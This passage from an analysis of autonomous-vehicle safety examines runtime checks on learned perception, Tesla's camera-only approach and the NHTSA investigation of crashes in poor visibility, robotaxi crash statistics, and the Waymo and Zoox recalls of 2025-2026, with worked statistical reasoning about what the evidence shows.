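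This is a good result, but the manual inspection could only improve the score, because it covered the apparent misses and not the 7,402 apparent detections. Successive frames also show the same obstacles, so it is safer to count scenes than frames. Finding no misses in 16 scenes gives an upper bound of 19% on the share of scenes with a miss.

They then ran about 2,400 simulations in which the car started 10 to 100 metres behind a stopped vehicle, at 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, they deleted the stopped vehicle from Apollo's list of objects. Below the speed limit, the check led to the same outcomes in these runs as braking from the first instant. Above the limit, more of these runs ended in collisions than with immediate braking.

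The simulation is better evidence for the braking logic than for the detection limits, because it used one kind of obstacle and only three starting speeds below the limit. The mathematical analysis covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise. If the filter deleted a real obstacle, the guarantee would fail even though the proof is correct.

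### False alarms and sudden braking

The check brakes the car when the lidar program reports an obstacle in its path and the learned detector doesn't. This disagreement can mean that the learned detector missed an obstacle or that the lidar program raised a false alarm, perhaps because of a cloud of exhaust, and the software can't tell which. Suppose, for illustration, that the learned detector has one dangerous miss every 100,000 kilometres and the lidar program has one false alarm every 1,000. The car would then brake unnecessarily 100 times for each collision it prevented.

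Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of false alarms in a drive that began at 1 metre per second, with the other vehicle in the next lane. The check caused some extra braking but hardly changed the speed. This test gives little evidence about the effect on a fast road with traffic close behind. At 17.7 metres per second, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 27 metres before starting to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, any smaller gap ends in a collision.

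Engineers could require two scans to agree before the car brakes. At ten scans a second, waiting for the second scan would use up about 1.8 of the 21 metres. They could also save hard braking for close obstacles and have the car slow gently for distant or doubtful ones, much as Stanley's camera could only reduce the car's speed.

The six train detectors have the same problem, because any one of them can stop the train. If each raised one false alarm every ten hours, the train would brake about every 100 minutes. Peleska and colleagues treat false alarms as reducing availability, not safety. This is more reasonable for a train than for a car, since the signalling keeps the next train at a distance. But a freight company would still not buy a train that stopped so often.

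Bansal and colleagues limit the check to obstacles that Apollo misses. If a deer jumps in front of the car and Apollo doesn't detect it, the check applies the brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the check no longer intervenes, even if the car is going to hit the deer, because swerving into another car might be worse and the lidar program can't determine whether it would be.

### Checking things that have a meaning

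A stop sign requires a train to stop but isn't in its path, so a geometric obstacle check doesn't help. To check a sign reader, engineers have to describe what the signs look like. Roßbach and Leuschel did this for three railway-yard signs in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023). One sign means stop and the other two allow the train to pass. They look alike except for the angle of two half-circles, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees.

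A learned sign detector passes the picture, the bounding box it drew and its answer to a hand-written runtime monitor. The monitor accepts the answer if the box contains two separate shapes of similar size and angle, and that angle is within 18 degrees of the expected angle. Roßbach and Leuschel tested the monitor with three sizes of the same detector on 28,283 artificial pictures containing 43,638 signs.

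| Detector | False alarms, alone | False alarms, with monitor | Signs found, alone | Signs found, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The monitor removed almost every false alarm, but it also removed 10% to 15% of the correct detections. Each check took 0.7 milliseconds. Like SMIRK's guard, the monitor could not recover signs that the detectors had missed, which were 39% to 48% of the total.

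If the monitor wrongly rejects a sign and the train ignores it, the train waits longer than necessary at a "pass" sign but may run into danger at a stop sign. The published totals don't separate these two errors. A cautious design would stop the train whenever the monitor rejects a sign. Roßbach and Leuschel made the test pictures by pasting altered copies of a few signs onto photographs taken from trains, so the monitor may do worse on real signs that are bent or dirty. They call for field tests before any real use.

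### Relying on the checker

Roßbach and Leuschel want only the monitor, not the learned detector, to need formal verification. That leaves much less to verify, but any mistake in the monitor matters more. The lidar check, for example, depends on calibration. If a knock tilts the lidar up by half a degree, each beam passes about 18 centimetres higher at 21 metres. A beam that should have hit the top of a 75-centimetre obstacle may now go over it, and the calculated speed limit will be too high.

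A learned monitor is harder to rely on because nobody can calculate its limits this way. Ranjbar and colleagues describe one that learns what normal sequences of lidar scans look like and, like SMIRK's guard, flags those it can't reconstruct well. On recordings with artificial obstacles added, it was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for an earlier method, and it needed only 98 kilobytes of memory. If it classified every scan from a lidar that turns ten times a second, it would make about one mistake per second. It might help engineers choose recordings to review, but it makes too many mistakes to control the brakes.

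## Tesla: replacing radar and hand-written code with learned camera perception

The freight-train design adds detectors so that one can catch what another misses. Tesla instead removed the sensors that could have checked its cameras. Its customers use the resulting perception module in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver must watch the road. Since January 2026, Tesla has also run robotaxis with no employee on board.

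### Taking out the radar, then the code

Tesla once advertised radar as a safeguard. Its website listed eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors that measure short distances with sound, and a forward radar "capable of seeing through heavy rain, fog, dust and even the car ahead", according to a passage copied on the forum of IPVM, a publication about security cameras.

Tesla says it began building the Model 3 and Model Y without radar in 2021. The Model S and Model X followed in 2022. That October, Tesla announced that it would drop the ultrasonic sensors too. Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision* reports that Tesla replaced them with a learned "occupancy network", which uses camera images to estimate which space around the car is occupied. The new software did not match the old at first. According to Electrek (2022), Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph on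 cars without radar until May 2022.

With version 12 of FSD, in 2024, Tesla also replaced much of the hand-written driving code with one neural network trained on video. This makes it harder to determine after a crash whether the car failed to detect something or detected it and drove badly. Investigators of the Uber crash could identify the rule that kept the software from assigning jaywalkers the goal of crossing the road, but a network that turns images into driving commands has no such rule to inspect.

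### Distance from pictures

A pixel records the direction light came from, but not how far it travelled. Software has to infer the distance, for example from an object's apparent size. Suppose a stopped car 1.8 metres wide is 100 metres ahead, and the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels. The stopped car's width in the image is

2,000 × 1.8 / 100 = 36 pixels

At 30 metres per second, the moving car gets 3 metres closer in a tenth of a second, and the width grows to 37.1 pixels. An error of one pixel in the first measurement would shift the estimated distance by almost 3 metres, about as far as the car moved, so the software needs many images to work out how fast the car is closing in. Roadside objects are easier to measure because they slide across the image as the car passes, while an object straight ahead, which the car may hit, hardly moves across the image.

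An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes. It extracts features such as edges and textures from each image, then matches them to places in the world using the cameras' calibration, which Tesla's cars estimate while driving. After combining several images, it gives each cube a probability of being filled. To train the network, engineers need to know which cubes were filled during recorded drives. They can get this from a lidar on a development car, or by reconstructing the scene using images from later in the drive, since an object that looks like a smudge at 100 metres is easy to locate once the camera has driven past it.

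The network can mark a cube as filled without classifying the object in it, so it can detect an overturned trailer even if its list of classes doesn't include trailers. The result looks like a lidar scan, but the network infers which cubes are filled from what it learned in training, rather than measuring them as lidar does. If fog completely hides a truck, the image contains no evidence of it, and the network may well mark the space as free because most of the space above a road is empty in training recordings.

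### What radar or lidar would add

| | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Part of the image may be overexposed | Unaffected | Some extra noise |
| Fog or dust | Loses contrast and range | Little affected | Loses range, severely in dense fog |
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and street lamps | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Distance | Inferred | Measured | Measured |
| Closing speed | Inferred from several images | Measured directly | Usually calculated from several scans |
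| Signs, signals and lane markings | Good | Poor | Limited |

Radar is the natural sensor to pair with a camera in fog, and either radar or lidar would help in the dark. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said the cameras have difficulty with small animals on dark roads.

Tesla's main argument against radar is that it can conflict with the cameras. A conventional car radar has poor angular resolution, so a metal bridge over the road can look much like a stopped truck under it. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an open road, the software must either follow the radar and brake for bridges, or follow the camera, which makes the radar pointless. Musk has said that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, and Electrek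 summarised the company's view as not letting radar data "pollute the system".

That was a serious objection to the radar Tesla had. But a disagreement between sensors is evidence that one of them is wrong, and the freight-train design uses it to detect faults. Removing radar means the software no longer has to settle disagreements, but it also removes a warning that the camera may be failing. Better radars weaken the objection further. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, relays an Electrek report that Musk privately accepted that high-resolution radar with vision would beat vision alone, but thought no radar was good enough at the time.

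Tesla also argues that people drive by sight, on roads designed for it. This is true, but people also have multi-vehicle crashes in fog, and a driver dazzled by the sun can lower a visor or slow down.

Tesla also argues that learned perception improves with data, of which it has a lot. It claims in one post that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, which "means FSD can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". This doesn't follow, because more recordings of fog can teach a network to recognise fog and slow down, but they can't help it detect an object whose light doesn't reach the lens.

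A fair test of removing radar would drive the same car through the same fog with its radar on and off, but Tesla's published claims rest on other comparisons. Thubron reports in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* that, according to Tesla, cars without radar kept or improved their safety ratings, but standard safety tests take place mostly in good visibility, where radar adds least. In *Article 39*, Tesla cites more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities without a safety-critical event. Those scenarios are encounters with things like traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks. Tesla also acknowledges there that its fleet studies don't control for weather, lighting or traffic. If drivers switch FSD off in fog, those difficult miles count as manual driving.

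The simulations by Miao and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because the cars that failed in bad weather stayed safe in the same weather when given perfect perception. This isolates the effect of degraded perception on safety, but doesn't show how much of the lost safety a real radar would restore.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility with FSD on. It examined FSD's degradation detection, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 and reported nine crashes, including one that killed a person and one that injured a person.

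The agency found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicle detection and the check for impaired cameras therefore failed together, as one would expect when both depend on the same cameras.

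Tesla started work on an update to the self-check on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars. The company has also announced "direct photon counting", which it says eliminates the effect of glare. Raw counts from the image sensor could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards near a bright light, but they can't recover a truck hidden by dust.

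NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The opening document (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles those cars drove with FSD on in fog or glare. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. These limits also make the fleet's enormous mileage less useful as training data, since a company has to find rare failures before it can learn from them.

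On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asks for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the contents are not public and that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow case, so it may not be an admission. In another request, the agency lists public statements by Tesla and Musk, including Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate.

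Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, mentions no outcome. Electrek gives 18 months as the usual limit for an engineering analysis, which would mean September 2027. Outsiders can't follow the evidence in the meantime. When the case was upgraded, nearly all of the 55 documents on its public page were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same obstacle in newer federal records, which report that FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, was on in three more fatal crashes.

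### A camera that can't tell it is blind

The self-check is difficult because an empty road and a hidden truck can produce nearly the same picture. Software with only cameras has to judge visibility from the picture itself, perhaps by its contrast or by how far ahead the lane markings can be seen. NHTSA asks Tesla for the size of the training, test and validation sets behind two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", how many examples show fog, glare or dust, and where Tesla set the threshold. The failsafe is presumably also a learned classifier, then, with its own misses and false alarms.

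False alarms are a reason to make the self-check less sensitive. Suppose severe glare affects one minute of driving in 1,000, and the self-check wrongly warns in 1% of ordinary minutes. The driver then gets about ten false warnings for each real one. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why. Annoying drivers less would be an understandable reason, but a driver who has stopped paying attention could easily miss a silent yellow message.

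Some drivers stop watching the road. A 22-year-old driver told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on when his car hit a parked police car in California in October 2026, Digital Trends reports, although nobody has yet confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on. An attentive driver is a fairly independent check on the system, because the driver looks from a different position, notices thick fog, and can slow down without any message from the car.

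With nobody at the wheel, the car has to know how far it can see in order to choose its speed. Using the same braking formula as the lidar check, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the highest safe speeds for a stationary obstacle are:

| Distance at which the cameras reliably detect it | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 150 m | 95 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph |
| 20 m | 30 mph |

If fog cuts the cameras' range from 150 metres to 20 and the self-check misses the change, a car at 60 mph can't stop in time, even if every other part works as designed. A driver who is already watching the road would only be inconvenienced by the missed change, but a driverless car may have no other reason to slow down. A remote operator would be little help, because the operator presumably sees the road through the same cameras.

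### The robotaxis

The nine crashes involved customers' cars, so they are weak evidence about the safety of the robotaxis, which run in a few cities and stay mostly on slower streets. Early robotaxis also carried a safety operator. In February, Fortune (2026) reported an Electrek estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles over about 800,000 miles, a rate nearly four times Tesla's figure for human drivers. That comparison was harsh because the robotaxi crashes included reversing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which many human drivers would never report.

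Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) cites company figures showing 3.1 million miles by 18 October, about two thirds of them in Austin. Of the total, 862,000 were driven at night and 113,000 in rain. The count excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), a safety driver must still be in the car.

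On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over in an emergency. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers found that the public version contains no information (*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). NHTSA is also considering a petition about robotaxis speeding in school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists four reports and no crashes.

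In its latest announcement, on 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't make clear whether this includes supervised driving. It probably does, unless the service grew very fast. Tesla's live counter showed about 3.64 million driverless miles on 25 October and had risen by some 75,000 a day over the preceding week. At that pace it would have reached about 6.5 million by 2 December.

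### Crashes at walking pace

UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), relaying Electrek's reporting, counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in NHTSA's database for automated vehicles. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. Other vehicles caused some of the crashes. In one of the Cybercab's four driverless crashes, it drove into a large pothole full of water, and in another it drove over a concrete edge, a sidewalk and a kerb. Both suggest that the car had trouble judging the shape of the ground, although the reports don't establish the cause. The other four Cybercab crashes happened with a test driver on board, one at 53 mph, and Tesla withheld their descriptions.

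People still oversee the driverless cars remotely, and sometimes drive them. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) describes five collisions after a remote operator had taken control, including one with a metal fence at 8 mph and one with a construction barrier at 9 mph. The operators made the immediate errors, but in at least some cases they had taken over because the software got stuck. Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators step in, so outsiders can't calculate how risky remote driving is or how much the cars depend on it.

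Tesla reports that its robotaxi fleet had no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists up to 18 October. If human drivers would have had an average of m such events over the same distance, an equally safe fleet would have about an e⁻ᵐ chance of having none.

| Event | Expected with human drivers, by Tesla's estimate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
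| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |

The injury result is good evidence that the robotaxis cause fewer injuries than people do, provided that Tesla's estimate for human drivers applies to the same slow streets and is based on the same way of counting collisions. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It excludes, for instance, a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi, which seems fair if the human figure excludes such cases too.

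The pedestrian result provides almost no evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, since a fleet that was no safer would probably have the same clean record. The rain figures are no better, because human drivers would cause about 0.33 injury collisions over the 113,000 miles driven in rain at Tesla's average rate, and an equally risky fleet would have a 72% chance of causing none. Tesla's published breakdown gives no mileage for fog, dust or low sun, the conditions in NHTSA's investigation. It also doesn't show how often the cars detected that their cameras were degraded, or how they responded.

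## Waymo and Zoox, 2025-2026: driverless fleets, recalls and a disputed repair

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept the radar and lidar that Tesla gave up. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles in late November 2026, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Amazon's Zoox had 105 in July. With nobody at the wheel, a mistake that a safety driver would have corrected can end in a traffic citation or a crash.

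Four of the recalls that Waymo and Zoox issued between December 2025 and July 2026 concern software that drove incorrectly around school buses, floodwater, roadworks and smoke. The companies own all the cars and update their software remotely, without taking them to a garage. Manufacturers write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so each explanation below is the company's own.

### People who answer questions

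Waymo's cars combine lidar, radar and cameras. Learned models find and classify objects and predict where they will go. Waymo distributes its driving software in dated releases, and the models presumably do not change between releases.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. Remote staff do not watch each car continuously. In the incident the NTSB describes, the car stopped and sent a question, an agent in Michigan answered it, and the car drove on by itself. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reports that Waymo also has such staff in the Philippines.

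This is much less than human monitoring, because the agent becomes involved only after the software flags uncertainty. A car that confidently classifies a closed lane as open will not request help. Remote assistance can also run short when many cars need it at once. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) mentions a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock. If hundreds of cars request help with dark traffic lights within ten minutes, a team sized for an ordinary day will keep most of them waiting.

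Zoox calls its version teleguidance. An earlier Zoox recall, documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), covered rare cases in which the software could lose track of a person lying right beside a stopped or barely moving car, and the car could drive off. Zoox pointed out that if the person was there because of a collision, a separate system would detect the impact and notify the teleguidance team. That system is a useful check because it doesn't need the main software to keep tracking the person, but it works only after the car has hit someone.

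### Fewer injuries, by Waymo's count

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the number of cars grew.

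The strength of the evidence for a 95% reduction in serious crashes depends on how many crashes it is based on. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had one. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from 72% to 99.9%. If the robotaxis had 10 crashes where human drivers would have had 200, the reduction would still be 95%, but the interval would narrow to between 91% and 98%.

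The number of crashes human drivers would have had is harder to estimate. The estimate should come from the same streets at the same hours and count the same events. As with Tesla's robotaxis, comparing all crashes makes driverless cars look worse relative to human drivers than they are, because people often don't report minor crashes. Comparing only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments removes much of this bias.

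Other differences can tilt the comparison in the robotaxis' favor. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with worn brakes. A fleet that beats this average prevents injuries, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo's software drives better than a sober person in the same model of car. Freeways also have few crashes per mile, so a company that adds freeway trips will usually see its overall crash rate fall even if its software hasn't improved. For a fair comparison, the human benchmark has to include the same share of freeway driving.

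Even a perfect comparison of crashes would leave out most of the problems described below. For example, a car that illegally passes a school bus with an extended stop arm does not appear in injury data if no child happens to be crossing.

### How many miles without a death

Injuries are common enough for such comparisons, but deaths are much rarer. By the 3/n rule, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated.

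A California State Assembly paper gives Waymo's driving since 2023 as 61.5 million miles, apparently in California alone. If nobody had died in a crash involving those cars, the upper bound would be

3 / 61.5 million ≈ 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles

or 4.5 times the human rate. Human drivers would have caused an average of 0.67 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have had a 51% chance of a clean record.

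Waymo's national total is larger and growing quickly. The company told IBTimes UK in May 2026 that it provides over half a million trips a week. If we assume that trips average 5 miles, the fleet drives 2.5 million miles a week with passengers and would cover 275 million in about two years. A company with thousands of taxis can drive that distance, which was far beyond the reach of any test fleet in the earlier cases.

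A comparison with the national death rate should include deaths the robotaxi didn't cause, for example when a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light and dies, because the national rate includes such cases. The national rate also counts each death once, while a death in a crash between two cars counts toward both cars' totals. The average car is therefore involved in somewhat more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the target a little easier to meet. But the national rate also includes fast rural roads, where robotaxis don't drive.

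Software updates are a bigger problem. The school-bus recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to that of 5 November, 11 weeks later. If a release lasted 11 weeks, the fleet would drive 27.5 million miles on it at the pace assumed above. Even with no deaths over those miles, Waymo could show only that the release's death rate was below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Waymo would replace the release long before the fleet had driven enough miles on it to show that it was as safe as a human driver.

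Injury data provides evidence sooner. At the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers, 27.5 million miles would result in about 80 injury collisions. If the fleet had 15, the reduction would be about 81%, with a confidence interval from 69% to 90%. A single release can therefore yield decent evidence about injuries, but not in time to protect the people who encounter it in its first week.

An assessor could still use the older miles by arguing that most of the system hasn't changed, but that argument would have failed for the August release.

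### What the software detected

| Recall | Vehicles | Did the software detect the hazard? | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Yes | Stopped or began to stop, then drove on |
| Waymo, flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Yes | Slowed, but did not stop |
| Waymo, freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Not in Phoenix, unclear near San Francisco | Drove into closed areas |
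| Zoox, heavy smoke, July 2026 | 105 | Apparently not in time | Drove into a fire scene, then braked hard |

### Water of unknown depth

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed.

The software recognised the hazard but chose the wrong response, although recognition and choice are harder to separate here than the recall suggests. The right response depends on the water's depth, and cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface. Stanley's planner let the car drive over ground with no laser readings so that it wouldn't swerve around puddles, which was reasonable in a desert. On a fast city road after a storm, a car that can't tell a puddle from a flood has to stop or turn back, sometimes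 for only a puddle.

The same day, Waymo applied an interim remedy that changed the operational design domain, using weather controls and new map restrictions meant to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. The recall covers driverless software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before this storm exposed it. The restrictions probably didn't solve the problem. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

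### Thirteen cars on three days

The construction recall covers 13 events on three days. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix into planned freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones.

In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a failure of perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the San Francisco events to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. If the software gave too much priority to other hazards, such as a truck alongside, it may still have detected every cone. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up although there were construction signs, lights and police ahead.

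Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, whereas if one person misreads a closure sign, the next driver may well read it correctly. Five driverless cars that enter the same closure are therefore statistically closer to one failure than to five independent ones.

Waymo had restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and lifted the limits after making operational changes. It restricted freeway driving again after 18 May. The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, which is sensible because the software doesn't have to be certain. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered construction zones.

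Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Potter reports that three of them entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway service everywhere. The company says the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. On 19 November it filed a further recall for closed freeway lanes and, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, was still working on the remedy.

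The second recall filed that day concerns police directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. Waymo's description suggests that the software stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. Uber's software had a related fault in Tempe, where it dropped an object's history because the object's classification had changed.

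### Smoke

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, so this is mainly a failure of perception. The late braking suggests that the car eventually detected something, but the report doesn't identify what. Developers want the car to ignore steam from a manhole and exhaust on a cold morning, but a filter that removes those from the lidar data may also remove thin smoke. Smoke is also a sign that people and hoses may be on the road beyond it.

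Zoox reviewed its records and found no similar event. How reassuring this is depends on how many times its cars had met heavy smoke, since one failure in two encounters would be a poor record. Zoox released new software on 15 July and filed the recall the next day. The week before, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

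### How a stopped car decided to go

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the arm retracts. Waymo had designed its cars to do this. The cars also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses.

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car running this software would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus. While the car waited, the software would calculate from the new predictions that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would move it out of the way although the stop arm was still out.

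The cars had therefore detected the bus and its signals. The error arose between prediction and the choice of action. The recall report doesn't state whether the new prediction method was learned, but it very probably was, since Waymo's researchers have published neural networks for this task for years.

This shows why test results from before an update may not hold after it, even for parts that did not change. The feature for priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. An engineer who checked which parts had changed would have found it untouched and might have carried over its test results. But the feature took its input from the predictor, and it behaved differently when the predictions changed, although the new predictor may have been more accurate on average. To find the fault, a tester had to run the whole system with a stopped bus and continue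 until the bus retracted its stop arm, because the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped.

### The repair

In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction before its next regular software update. After validation that the recall report describes as successful, it sent the correction to all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

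Violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* dates five to November and another to 1 December. Some of the cars in the November cases may not yet have received the correction, but the car in the December case must have.

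Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it would stop driving during the hours when school buses load and unload, as the district had requested. Waymo agreed to a recall but, Wilson reports, declined to restrict its hours. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a statement in which Waymo said it believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance.

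The recall report of 10 December lists 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November. The incident of 1 December is not among them, so either it led to no citation or Waymo attributed it to something else.

### A second way to pass a bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane drove past the bus. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the agent, in Michigan, answered no. The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car, and nobody was hurt.

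The November correction could not have prevented this, because the cause was different. The software produced an uncertain result about the bus, requested help from remote staff, and acted on a wrong answer. Requesting help is normally the cautious choice, but here the car would have stayed where it was if it had been programmed to wait when uncertain. A safer rule would let remote staff keep a car waiting on their judgment alone, but require a second check, such as the bus moving off, before they can release it.

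Five human drivers passed the same bus, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. The robotaxi behaved fairly well compared with human drivers, but the law applies regardless of what other drivers do, and Waymo can correct thousands of cars at once.

The incident also shows the difference between verification and validation. Waymo could verify that the correction stopped cars from moving off to clear the way. Validation would have to establish whether its cars now wait for school buses, which also depends on how the software detects the lights and what the remote staff do.

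### What it takes to test a correction

Replaying the recorded violations with the new software is an obvious first test, but it is easy to pass, as was Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash. The remaining mistakes will be in encounters nobody has recorded yet.

Road data can come quickly. Suppose that a faulty car drove off too early at one stopped bus in 200, and Waymo wanted to show at 95% confidence that the corrected rate was below one in 2,000. It would need 6,000 encounters without a failure. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped bus per school day, the fleet would collect them in two days. (All these rates are invented. Waymo has published none.)

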